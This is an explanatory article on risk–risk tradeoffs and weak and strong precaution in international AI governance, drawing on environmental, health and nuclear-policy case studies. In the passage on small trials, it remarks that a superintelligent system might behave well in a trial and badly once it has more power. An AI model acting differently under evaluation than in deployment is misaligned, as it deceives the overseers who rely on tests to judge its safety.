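# Risk–risk tradeoffs and two-sided precaution in international AI governance

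## How a remedy for AI danger can create dangers of its own

International restraint on artificial intelligence (AI) is any rule or agreement among states that slows, limits or stops the development or release of advanced AI. Most of its supporters have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They most want to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The opposite policy, openness, lets developers build and release AI without prior permission and publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to copy and run it.

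Restraint could take several forms. Capability limits would forbid systems that can do certain things, such as design a pathogen or build their own successors. A compute cap would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and inspectors could check compliance by tracking advanced chips, which only a few companies make. Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before a large training run or a release. States could also ban the most advanced work or pool it in one shared project. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 mix these tools, and some aim only at pacing, which means slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up.

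As of December 2026, no government has published the terms of such an agreement. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers went further in September, when they made public commitments on slowing down (Atlantic Council, *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

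Any of these measures could also do harm. A compute cap strict enough to stop a dangerous system would probably slow some drug discovery too, and an inspectorate strong enough to enforce the cap could abuse its power. Health and environmental regulators have dealt with this kind of problem for decades and supplied most of the vocabulary for it.

### What goes into the comparison

The danger that a policy's makers set out to reduce is the target risk. A countervailing risk is a danger that the policy itself creates or increases. Both terms come from Graham and Wiener, the editors of *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book of case studies on topics from drinking water to elderly drivers. An ancillary benefit is a reduction in some other danger that the policy brings about without aiming at it. Risk–risk analysis puts the three together:

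> Net fall in risk = fall in target risk + ancillary benefits − countervailing risks

Car airbags show how a safety measure can kill some people while saving more. Wiener, in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), cites US government figures from 1997. Passenger-side airbags had by then saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, a net gain of 132 lives. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19. Airbags on both sides saved more people than they killed, but the net figure for the passenger side does not show that those killed were children.

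A weaker airbag would have saved some of the children but failed to save some of the adults. Wiener describes such choices as movement along a frontier, where more protection against one risk means less against the other. Putting children in the back seat and fitting airbags that adjust to the occupant avoids this tradeoff by lowering both risks, which Graham and Wiener call a "risk-superior" move.

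A remedy's side effects should be measured against what would have happened without it. Wiener points out that when workers strip asbestos from a building, the countervailing risk is only the extra danger they face compared with the jobs they would otherwise have done. Likewise, a treaty that hands power to a few licensed companies adds to the concentration of power only to the extent that those companies would not have gained it anyway. An analyst who compares the treaty with an ideal world, rather than with the world that openness would produce, will overstate its side effects. An analyst can also overstate the treaty's benefits by crediting it with preventing a disaster that other safeguards would have prevented.

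Ancillary benefits entered the formula after a dispute. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), objected that analysts had counted only the bad side effects of regulation, which biased their conclusions against it. One of their counterexamples is the limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which was meant to clean the air but also reduced deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, maintains that the 1995 book had already called for counting such benefits. Both sides now agree that good side effects should be counted. For AI, a compute cap aimed at loss of control might also make it harder for criminals to get powerful hacking tools, and that would count in its favour.

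A harder disagreement is over whether to count the health effects of lost wealth. Expensive rules make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Graham and Wiener doubted that this effect belongs in risk–risk analysis, because any government spending can have it. Rascoff and Revesz would include it. They argue that other government decisions also produce direct side effects, so Graham and Wiener's reasoning would exclude those too. The question matters a great deal for AI because lost economic growth is a large part of the potential harm from restraint. If a rule delays a cure by ten years, the link between them is fairly direct. Deaths from a slightly smaller world economy follow from the rule through a much longer chain of causes, so estimates of them are weaker.

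Claims that a policy creates a countervailing risk need evidence too. In 1999 industry groups persuaded a US appeals court that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ignored a benefit of ground-level ozone, which blocks some ultraviolet light. They argued that cutting smog would therefore cause skin cancers and cataracts. The court ordered the agency to consider this effect. According to Rascoff and Revesz, the EPA did so and judged the harm negligible compared with the health gains, though some economists thought it had given the evidence too little weight. *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, a review of many such claims in the environmental and health literature, found that only a small number were real tradeoffs. That is a reason to examine each alleged downside of AI restraint separately. It does not show that the downsides are small, because a chemical often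 has a safer substitute, and it is unclear whether a general-purpose technology does.

Institutions tend to misjudge a regulation's overall effect on risk in predictable ways. Regulators with a narrow mandate neglect harms outside it, especially when the people harmed have no voice in the decision. An agency set up only to prevent loss of control would have little reason to count patients who miss a treatment, and people in states outside the treaty might have no say. Rascoff and Revesz found the opposite bias at the review stage, where the White House budget office and the courts gave more attention to regulation's bad side effects than to its good ones. An AI treaty could suffer from the first bias while diplomats draft it and from the second when its opponents attack it.

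### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same people** | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| **Different people** | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

Consider a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI models, with loss of control as its target risk.

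A **risk offset** cancels part of the protection that the policy was supposed to provide. Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), a review of the book, describes how fuel-economy rules made cars cheaper to run, so people drove more and burned some of the fuel they had saved. Under the treaty, chips and know-how could pile up while the cap is in force, creating an overhang. If the cap then collapses, developers could use all of it at once, and capability could jump faster than anyone can test the new systems. The danger is again loss of control, and it threatens the same people.

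**Risk substitution** exposes the same people to a different harm. US regulators once required manufacturers to treat children's pyjamas with a flame retardant called Tris, which protected the children from fire but raised their risk of some cancers. Similarly, states might enforce a compute cap by giving an international body the power to inspect every large data centre and shut it down. The body would protect the public from runaway AI but expose the public to abuse of that power.

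In **risk transfer**, the same kind of harm falls on different people, as when passenger airbags killed children. If companies respond to the cap by moving to a country that has not signed, a badly tested system could escape its operators' control there and disable the local power grid. The move would make people in the signatory states somewhat safer from that kind of accident while putting people in the host country at greater risk.

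In **risk transformation**, the remedy creates a different harm for different people. Clearing toxic waste, for example, protects the neighbours from disease but exposes the cleanup crew to accidents at work. The compute cap might delay a cheap AI system for diagnosing illness, which would leave patients with untreated disease, especially in countries with few doctors.

The table fits the pyjamas example better than it fits AI. A loss of control on a world scale would threaten everyone, so strictly speaking, anyone the treaty harms also belongs to the population it protects. The distinction between the same and different populations is still useful, because smaller accidents have local victims and because the burden of protecting everyone may fall mainly on one group, which the net sum does not show.

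### The ozone treaty and its side effects

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows several of these effects. Governments adopted it to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Ozone loss came mainly from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. As governments phased out CFCs, manufacturers first turned to related compounds called HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone because they contain no chlorine or bromine.

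But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. A kilogram of HFC-134a, common in air conditioners, warms the climate 1,470 times as much over a century as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, according to NOAA's *How has the protection of climate by the Montreal Protocol expanded* (2022). HFC emissions were equivalent to about one billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2020. Without new controls, they could have reached five billion by 2050 and nearly ten billion by 2100, enough to warm the planet by 0.3 to 0.5°C over the century. In Graham and Wiener's terms this is risk substitution, because a treaty meant to limit ultraviolet radiation added to a different danger, global warming, and both affect the whole world.

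In October 2016 the parties to the treaty amended it in Kigali, Rwanda. The Kigali Amendment, which took effect in 2019, requires countries to cut production and consumption of the most potent HFCs by more than 80 per cent over about thirty years. Developed and developing countries have separate timetables, according to UNEP's *Kigali* page. NOAA expects full compliance to limit the warming from HFCs to about 0.06°C. Some of the replacements for HFCs break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a long-lived chemical that may harm plants and animals, though its concentration in rain and seawater is so far generally well below toxic levels.

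Considering only the HFCs would misjudge the treaty, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too, and removing them was a very large ancillary benefit. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a paper from an environmental policy institute, estimates that the treaty is on course to avoid 2.5°C of warming by 2100. Cutting the gases themselves accounts for 1.7°C of that. Most of the rest comes from a healthier ozone layer, since excess ultraviolet light damages forests and other plants that store carbon.

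The 1.7°C probably includes the HFC cuts, which IGSD puts at up to 0.5°C, leaving at least 1.2°C for the older gases. On those figures, the treaty would have slowed warming this century even without the HFC cuts, though by much less. The EPA also warned that unchecked growth in HFCs would offset much of the climate benefit.

The correction came 29 years after the original agreement. It could wait that long because the harm built up gradually, scientists could measure the gases in the air, and the parties already met regularly (Kigali was their 28th meeting) and could amend the treaty. An AI agreement with similar monitoring, meetings and amendment procedures could deal with slow side effects such as lost growth. It would be much less useful against sudden ones, such as a jump in capability when a cap collapses.

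### Danger from staying put and danger from moving

The harms of restraint and of openness also differ in how they relate to time. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in its present condition, while transition risk is a one-off danger from moving to a new condition.

Nuclear weapons have involved both a transition risk and a state risk. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this extremely unlikely and went ahead. That transition risk was over within moments of the blast. The arsenals that followed, which held about 17,000 warheads when Baum was writing, created a state risk because every year in which they exist brings some chance of war.

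Even a small state risk grows large if it lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent over fifty years and 18 per cent over a hundred. The size of a transition risk depends on how well people have prepared by the time they make the transition, not on how many years have passed.

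The arrival of superintelligence would be a transition in this sense, with loss of control as its gravest risk. A world that holds back from it keeps its existing state risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, along with the deaths from diseases that a more capable AI might have helped to cure. Baum describes the general choice as one between using the technology and risking disaster, and doing without it and putting up with life as it is. The choice therefore depends as much on how bad life is without the technology as on how dangerous the technology is. Restraint lowers total risk only if the delay reduces the transition risk by more than the state risk that builds up in the meantime.

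AI also creates state risks. Criminals can misuse existing AI every year, and a pause on new models would leave that risk in place. Superintelligence might bring new state risks that last long after a successful transition.

### Weak and strong precaution

Those who favour restraint often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting before the evidence of harm is complete. The weak form permits protective action without proof of harm, while the strong form prohibits an activity until someone has shown it to be safe.

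The standard example of the weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. States are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities". The wording still leaves governments free to decide that a particular measure costs too much.

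The strong form of the precautionary principle is usually traced to a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin, in January 1998. They complained that existing methods gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove the damage afterwards. Their statement, reproduced in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* therefore treats the Rio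 Declaration's version as the weaker of the two.

Both texts are about the environment and health, but the difference between them also matters for AI. Under a rule modelled on Rio, a government could not refuse to consider a compute cap merely because nobody has proved that superintelligence would escape control, but it could still reject the cap for costing too much for the protection it gives. Under a rule modelled on Wingspread, a company would have to stop work on building superintelligence until it had shown that superintelligence was safe.

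The Wingspread signatories also called for examining "the full range of alternatives, including no action", but did not say whether "no action" means giving up the activity or letting it continue unrestricted. The ambiguity hardly matters for a factory that wants to release a new chemical, but it matters more when the protective measure is itself a major undertaking that could do serious damage, as an AI treaty might be. Wiener wrote in 2020 that threats to human survival make the best case for acting in advance, since nobody could learn from experiencing one, but that the precautions may create catastrophic risks of their own. Critics of the strong form of the precautionary principle start from the same observation. The most prominent, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that because every option carries risks, consistent precaution would forbid them all, including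 doing nothing.

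## The precautionary principle and the charge that it forbids everything

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that the precautionary principle forbids everything, but only in its strong form. Many forms fall between the strong and the weak. The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, says there are more than twenty definitions.

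In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle. A damage condition specifies the kind of harm that triggers the rule, such as serious, irreversible or catastrophic harm. A knowledge condition sets how strong the evidence must be that the activity could cause that harm. A remedy states what to do when an activity meets both conditions, from more research to an outright ban.

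The table applies Manson's structure to the two texts already described and to two others. One is the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, which Sunstein says was apparently the first international text to adopt a strong version of the principle. The other is a 2002 statement by the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder, which Kaivanto classes as "super-strong".

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
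| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage | Science falls short of full certainty | Do not use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement | Any harm to health or the environment | Science has not fully established cause and effect | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |
| World Charter for Nature | Potential adverse effects | Nobody fully understands the effects | Do not proceed |
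| Blackwelder | Significant damage to health or the environment | The nature or likelihood of the damage is uncertain | Stop until science shows that the damage will not occur |

Read literally, Blackwelder's version requires complete certainty. Kaivanto points out that even criminal courts require less, since "beyond reasonable doubt" corresponds to a probability above 99 per cent but below 100.

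Manson's three parts help separate disputes about AI that people often confuse. Two people who disagree about a compute cap may agree that loss of control would be catastrophic but differ on how much evidence should trigger action. Or they may agree on the evidence but differ on whether a cap is the right remedy. Manson also saw that a remedy is itself an activity, so it can meet the same two conditions as the activity it is supposed to stop. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid a remedy that might lead to catastrophe.

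### How the strong form rules out every option

Sunstein takes the strong form to mean that governments must regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He adds a minimum of scientific plausibility, because otherwise anyone's private fear would count. His argument then runs as follows:

1. The strong form forbids any course of action that might plausibly cause serious harm.
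2. Allowing a new technology might plausibly cause serious harm.
3. Restricting the technology might plausibly cause serious harm too.
4. The strong form therefore forbids both allowing and restricting it, along with any compromise that carries some of either risk.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Regulation can deprive people of something that would have saved their lives. Long drug trials, for example, protect patients from unsafe medicines but also make them wait for good ones. Regulation can also push people towards a dangerous substitute, as when a country that bans nuclear power burns more coal. Finally, regulation may harm people's health by making them poorer. This effect is disputed, and Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that regulation costs.

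His example of arsenic in US drinking water combines these harms. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the legal limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, the old limit was causing more than 100 deaths a year. Each year, the new limit would cost over $200 million and might save as few as six lives. If every $7 million of spending leads to one death, the new limit could also cause nearly 30 deaths a year, or about four if the figure is $50 million. The EPA also feared that higher costs would lead people to leave the local water system and drink from private wells, which often contain more arsenic. A principle that forbids any action that might cause serious harm would therefore rule out both limits.

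Officials can still choose by weighing the harms, and Sunstein thinks they should. His argument shows that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance, but the options can still differ in how dangerous they are. On the worst-case figures here, the old limit is more than three times as deadly as the new one.

Defenders of the strong form could object to the first step by saying that the burden of proof falls only on people who propose an activity, and that a government forbidding the activity is not proposing one. That is plausible when a regulator refuses to approve a new pesticide, but an AI treaty would itself be a large undertaking. If its supporters had to prove it safe before it took effect, they probably could not.

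### Why one danger hides the other

If strong precaution forbids everything, it is puzzling that so many people believe it tells them what to do. According to Sunstein, some of them use it for their own ends, like European farmers who invoke it against American competitors growing genetically modified crops. He attributes the others' belief to the way people think about risk.

People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so a new hazard troubles them more than a benefit they never receive. Many also believe that nature is mostly benign and that danger comes from human interference. People worry most about hazards that come easily to mind, which is why air travel frightens them more than heat waves. When an outcome is frightening enough, they stop considering how likely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people probably increased their risk by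 driving farther to avoid being shot. People also look at one problem at a time and miss a rule's effects elsewhere.

These habits of mind could lead people to favor restraint on AI, because a machine that escapes human control is a familiar story, while nobody can name the patient who will die because a drug arrived five years late. They can also work against restraint. Many people use AI every day and know its benefits at first hand, whereas a catastrophic loss of control has never happened and is therefore easy to dismiss. Someone who regards rapid progress as normal will also experience a pause as a loss.

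Sunstein grants that officials can be short-sighted and that people are often unrealistically optimistic. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, reports that supporters of the precautionary principle defend it by pointing to such failings, saying it corrects for how people mishandle probabilities. Sunstein replies that health and environmental values are often on both sides, so a rule that gives them extra weight does not settle which side to favour. The psychology can explain why someone overlooks a danger, but it gives no reason to think the overlooked danger is larger than the one they noticed.

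### The weak form and Steel's consistency test

The obvious response is to defend only the weak form of the principle, which Sunstein calls unobjectionable. He sets it aside for that reason, since no reasonable person insists on proof that a fire will happen before buying a smoke alarm. Defenders therefore face a dilemma, because the strong form seems incoherent and the weak form seems too obvious to be worth stating.

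The philosopher Daniel Steel answers both halves in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He treats the weak form as a constraint on governments' decision procedures, which should not let scientific uncertainty block action against a serious threat. This rules something out, because people who benefit from delay do demand proof. Sunstein's own example is tobacco, where a little scientific doubt muted a serious public health movement. Still, the constraint removes only one bad argument for inaction, and governments remain free to object to the cost.

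For the strong form, Steel proposes a proportionality requirement with two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, governments should prefer the less costly ones. Under the version he favours, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it can lead to catastrophe.

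Steel applies his version of the principle mainly to climate change. Warming is a plausible mechanism by which continued burning of fossil fuels could lead to catastrophe. He sees no comparable mechanism for a gradually rising carbon tax, although it has costs. His version therefore recommends the tax without also forbidding it. The same reasoning would not support an overnight ban on fossil fuels, which could cut off food and heating for billions of people.

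Steel's principle is a good answer to the claim that strong precaution must forbid everything. It sets a higher standard for what counts as a danger and applies the same standard to the remedy. How well it works for AI depends on the proposed restraint. Requiring developers to report large training runs has no plausible route to catastrophe, so it passes easily. A compute cap might fail because an overhang could build up while it is in force. A permanent worldwide ban, policed by a body that nobody can remove, might fail because it could entrench a tyranny. People who disagree about these specific mechanisms will also disagree about what the principle recommends.

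His test leaves two difficulties open. First, a measure can be consistent but too weak to work. If reporting requirements were the only restraint on AI to pass the test, the principle would endorse them even if they did almost nothing to prevent loss of control. Second, it is unclear where to set the damage condition. Under this rule, years of delayed cures can count against a treaty if "catastrophe" means millions of deaths, but not if it means human extinction. Neither definition is obviously correct, and the choice between them may decide the result.

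Any threshold also has the drawback that once a mechanism counts as plausible, the rule treats a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe the same as a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* places Steel among those who read the principle as a rule that can conflict with cost–benefit analysis and standard decision theory. Stephen Gardiner is another, and his version applies only when probabilities are unreliable.

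Regulators can also avoid paralysis by choosing a milder remedy than a ban. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* notes that the charge of paralysis applies especially when officials use precaution for yes-or-no decisions. Its example is a regulator with modern scientific knowledge deciding whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might refuse because of global warming, but that would also have meant giving up industrialisation and the escape from general scarcity. The regulator could instead allow the engine with periodic reviews of its effects, or start with small trials.

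Small trials would have suited steam engines, whose worst effects built up over two centuries, and they suit much of current AI. They are less informative about superintelligence, because a system might behave well in a trial and badly once it has more power. A trial that ends in loss of control may also do large-scale harm.

### Counting wrongly blocked and wrongly permitted technology

Opponents of precaution sometimes propose replacing it with an "innovation principle". According to the OECD, a European business forum proposed this principle in 2013, and it has no legal standing of its own. Under its mild form, governments should assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. Critics suspect corporate lobbyists of promoting it to neutralise precaution. Kaivanto argues that the weak precautionary principle and the weak innovation principle are compatible, because both require a regulator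 to count two possible errors, blocking a harmless technology and permitting a harmful one.

His model comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for making decisions from noisy evidence. Suppose a technology is either harmful or harmless, and the regulator has some test results. Divide the probability of those results if the technology is harmful by their probability if it is harmless. A ratio of 5 means that the results are five times as likely from a harmful technology. To keep expected costs as low as possible, the regulator should block the technology when this ratio is above the following threshold:

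> Threshold = (chance it is harmless ÷ chance it is harmful) × (cost of wrongly blocking − cost of rightly permitting) ÷ (cost of wrongly permitting − cost of rightly blocking)

The chances are those the regulator would assign before seeing the results. In an invented example, the chance of harm is 10 per cent, so the first fraction is 9. Wrongly permitting the technology costs 1,000 units, wrongly blocking it costs 10, and correct decisions are assumed, for simplicity, to cost nothing. The threshold is then 9 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.09, so the regulator should block the technology unless the evidence favours harmlessness by more than 11 to 1.

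Now suppose that blocking has a countervailing risk worth 200 units, which people suffer whether or not the technology was dangerous. Wrongly blocking the technology now causes a loss of 210 units, and rightly blocking it causes a loss of 200. The threshold becomes 9 × 210 ÷ 800, or about 2.4, so the regulator should permit the technology unless the evidence clearly points to harm. The threshold changed only because the regulator now counts the risk of blocking, not because anyone revised their view of how dangerous the technology is.

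In Kaivanto's model, a red light means the threshold is so low that practically any result would justify blocking, so waiting for more research is pointless. A green light means the threshold is so high that practically no result would justify blocking. An amber light covers the thresholds in between, where evidence can change the decision and the regulator should wait and monitor.

The width of the amber zone depends on the quality of the tests. If harmful and harmless systems look nearly the same in testing, the ratio will be close to 1 whatever the tests find. In the example, the regulator would then block at once if the threshold is 0.09 and permit at once if it is 2.4. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation. When people don't trust the science, they fall back on their own estimates of the two errors, and a small difference between those estimates can put them on opposite sides. That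 seems a fair description of arguments over AI, where no test reliably shows whether a future superintelligence would remain under control.

The model also shows why the strongest forms of both principles go wrong: each in effect treats one of the errors as infinitely bad. Kaivanto mentions people for whom no economic gain could justify losing even one species. If one group treats extinction this way and another treats the loss of freedom to innovate this way, no evidence can bring them to agree. If both treat the harms as finite, they can at least argue about how large they are.

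But the regulator has to estimate those amounts. Kaivanto assumes a single set of losses for all of society, which for an AI treaty would mean adding them up across countries and generations that disagree about how to value them. He also requires a separate estimate for each proposed measure, since a licensing system and a total ban have different side effects. It is therefore meaningless to ask whether precaution about AI is justified without specifying the measure.

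One of Kaivanto's practical suggestions is the regulatory sandbox, a trial in which a firm tests a product under supervision, for a limited time and with limited exposure. Keeping the trial small limits the harm a mistake can do and gives the regulator time to learn. In 2024 Britain's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices. He thinks sandboxes can work for particular uses of a general-purpose AI model but not for the model itself.

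### Nuclear shutdowns that cost lives

Most claims about the countervailing risks of AI restraint are predictions, but nuclear power provides two cases where economists could measure what happened after governments acted to reduce a frightening risk.

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the country's reactors went out of service and utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compares regions where prices rose by different amounts because they had relied on nuclear power to different degrees. People used less electricity where it became more expensive, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities, which contain some 28 per cent of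 Japan's population. If people elsewhere reacted in the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600.

The economists concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident. That comparison is not quite the right one for judging the shutdown, because closing reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The target risk was another accident, so the deaths from higher prices should be compared with the deaths that the shutdown could be expected to prevent, including those from a possible disaster worse than Fukushima. The shutdown may still have caused more deaths than it could be expected to prevent, but the economists did not calculate this.

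Germany responded to Fukushima by closing eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011 and scheduling the rest for closure. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how much each plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

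The 2019 working paper on Germany's nuclear phase-out put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year. Over 70 per cent of that came from air pollution, which it estimated was killing about 1,100 more people each year. The version published in 2022 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The study makes the right comparison, and even after the revision it finds that the phase-out's costs exceed any reasonable estimate of what it saved in accident risk and nuclear waste. *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, an industry report on the working paper from World Nuclear News, adds that higher electricity prices increased most producers' profits at consumers' expense. It also quotes the economists on how little the public understands about the harm from air pollution, which fits Sunstein's account of why people see only one of two dangers.

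These cases show that a precaution against a frightening technology can kill people, and in the German case there is strong evidence that it killed more than it saved. But we can't use them to calculate a figure for AI. Economists already knew how deadly coal smoke and cold homes are, and they could compare one region or hour with another. A worldwide limit on AI would leave no unrestricted place for comparison. The target risk is also harder to estimate. There have been enough reactor accidents to roughly estimate their frequency and damage, but there has been no worldwide loss of control over AI.

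A government that caps new AI models still needs to ask, as in the German case, what will replace the thing it takes away. In Germany the replacement was mainly coal. New AI models might be replaced by older models and human researchers, who would find the same cures more slowly. They might also be replaced by models built in a country outside the treaty, which could bring back the danger that the cap was meant to reduce.

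### False alarms and missing benefits

Critics of precaution also warn that it leads governments to regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report. They collected 88 alleged regulatory false alarms and checked each one. Most were real risks, cases where the science was not yet settled, warnings that had never led to regulation, or tradeoffs between two risks.

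Only four held up. Three of them mainly cost money: US restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, regulators' limits on food irradiation, and an unnecessary reaction to a fungal disease of maize. The fourth was the US swine flu campaign of 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused some deaths.

Only four of the 88 accusations held up, so the accusers were usually wrong or premature. This is not the error rate of precautionary regulation, because the 88 were not a sample of all precautionary rules. The agency that published the chapter supports precaution, and classing a case as unsettled depends on judgement, so a more sceptical reviewer might have found more than four, though probably not dozens.

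The finding is compatible with the nuclear studies because a false alarm is a warning about a danger that was not real. Nuclear accidents are a real danger, so the German phase-out would not count as a false alarm even if it killed more people than it saved. For AI, Hansen and Tickner's result is a reason not to dismiss early warnings as scaremongering, but it is little evidence of whether a treaty would do more good than harm. Many of their cases also concern particular products that regulators could study through laboratory tests or exposed populations, and nobody can yet study superintelligence in this way.

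Rascoff and Revesz call for parity, meaning that analysts should count regulation's good side effects along with the bad. This also applies to the German phase-out. An analyst who looked only for harms would count the coal smoke but miss any side benefits of closing the reactors, such as fewer targets for sabotage. On the published figures, such benefits would have to be very large to reverse the result.

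AI restraint could have substantial ancillary benefits. A slower release of powerful models would give software companies more time to repair weaknesses before criminals could exploit them, and give workers and schools more time to adapt. These benefits are as uncertain as the harms of restraint, so analysts should apply the same standard of evidence to speculative estimates of prevented cyberattacks as to speculative estimates of lost cures. Similarly, Sunstein shows that regulation might kill people, but this supports at most counting both the deaths it might cause and the deaths it might prevent.

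### The case against precaution for AI

ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, applied the criticism of precaution to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It predicted that precautionary rules would make AI development slower and more expensive, reduce quality and choice, raise prices, and hold back adoption and economic growth. It also warned that they would weaken national security, especially for countries competing with China. It recommended instead assuming that most innovations are beneficial and pose modest risks, and building guardrails where necessary. Co-author Daniel Castro said that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's "concrete benefits".

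The list is a useful record of what opponents of regulation expected before chatbots brought AI to the general public, but it is a weak argument about superintelligence. Most of the ten items are commercial costs, which matter but would not outweigh a real chance of catastrophe. The exceptions, lost social benefits and harm to national security, are countervailing risks in the full sense.

The contrast between speculative harms and concrete benefits is also weak, because in 2019 the largest benefits of advanced AI were forecasts, just like the largest dangers. Kaivanto describes ITIF's position as the mirror image of the strongest precautionary principle, and Sunstein's argument applies to both. If a merely possible harm is not enough to justify restricting AI, neither is a merely possible benefit enough to justify releasing it.

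Cost–benefit analysis can also favor early action. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI failures with epidemics. In closely connected systems, damage can multiply as it spreads, while the cost of intervening early often grows at a steady rate. If a fault doubles the number of systems it affects every week, a regulator who waits ten weeks for better evidence will face a problem about a thousand times as large. Ten weeks of extra safeguards cost only about ten times as much as one week.

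The argument is persuasive for measures like those Kolt and colleagues mention, such as requiring additional safeguards when interim tests reveal a dangerous capability. It applies less clearly to an international cap on AI, because lost growth compounds from year to year and the cost of a long restriction can multiply too. Kolt and colleagues also say their case depends on how closely AI systems are connected to one another and to critical infrastructure, which they leave for later research to work out in specific settings.

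### Whether international law already requires restraint

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They claim that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now extends beyond the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. In their view, enough experts are alarmed about AI to meet the principle's condition of "threats of serious or irreversible damage", so disagreement among scientists does not excuse inaction. They connect this with the right to life in human rights treaties, which they think requires states to protect people from such threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

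They can point to several rulings. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the due diligence duty of states that sponsor seabed mining applies where evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In an earlier case about a nuclear fuel plant, the same tribunal told Ireland and Britain that prudence required them to cooperate and exchange information about the risks. The European Court of Human Rights drew on the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess an industrial hazard seriously and inform the public.

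Other rulings that Druzin and colleagues cite in their footnotes support their case less. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body said that, at least outside environmental law, the precautionary principle still awaited an "authoritative formulation". A panel of the same organisation observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach to a river treaty did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues would like the principle to place that burden on AI developers, but they accept that this reading lacks sufficient international support. They also describe a weaker interpretation, under which the principle permits precautionary rules without requiring them.

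The weaker interpretation has stronger legal support, and it would still help a state defend restrictions on AI imports in a trade dispute. European courts and the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body have allowed governments to act on scientific evidence that is inconclusive or represents a minority view. None of these cases concerned AI, and a binding duty to regulate it would go considerably further than any of them.

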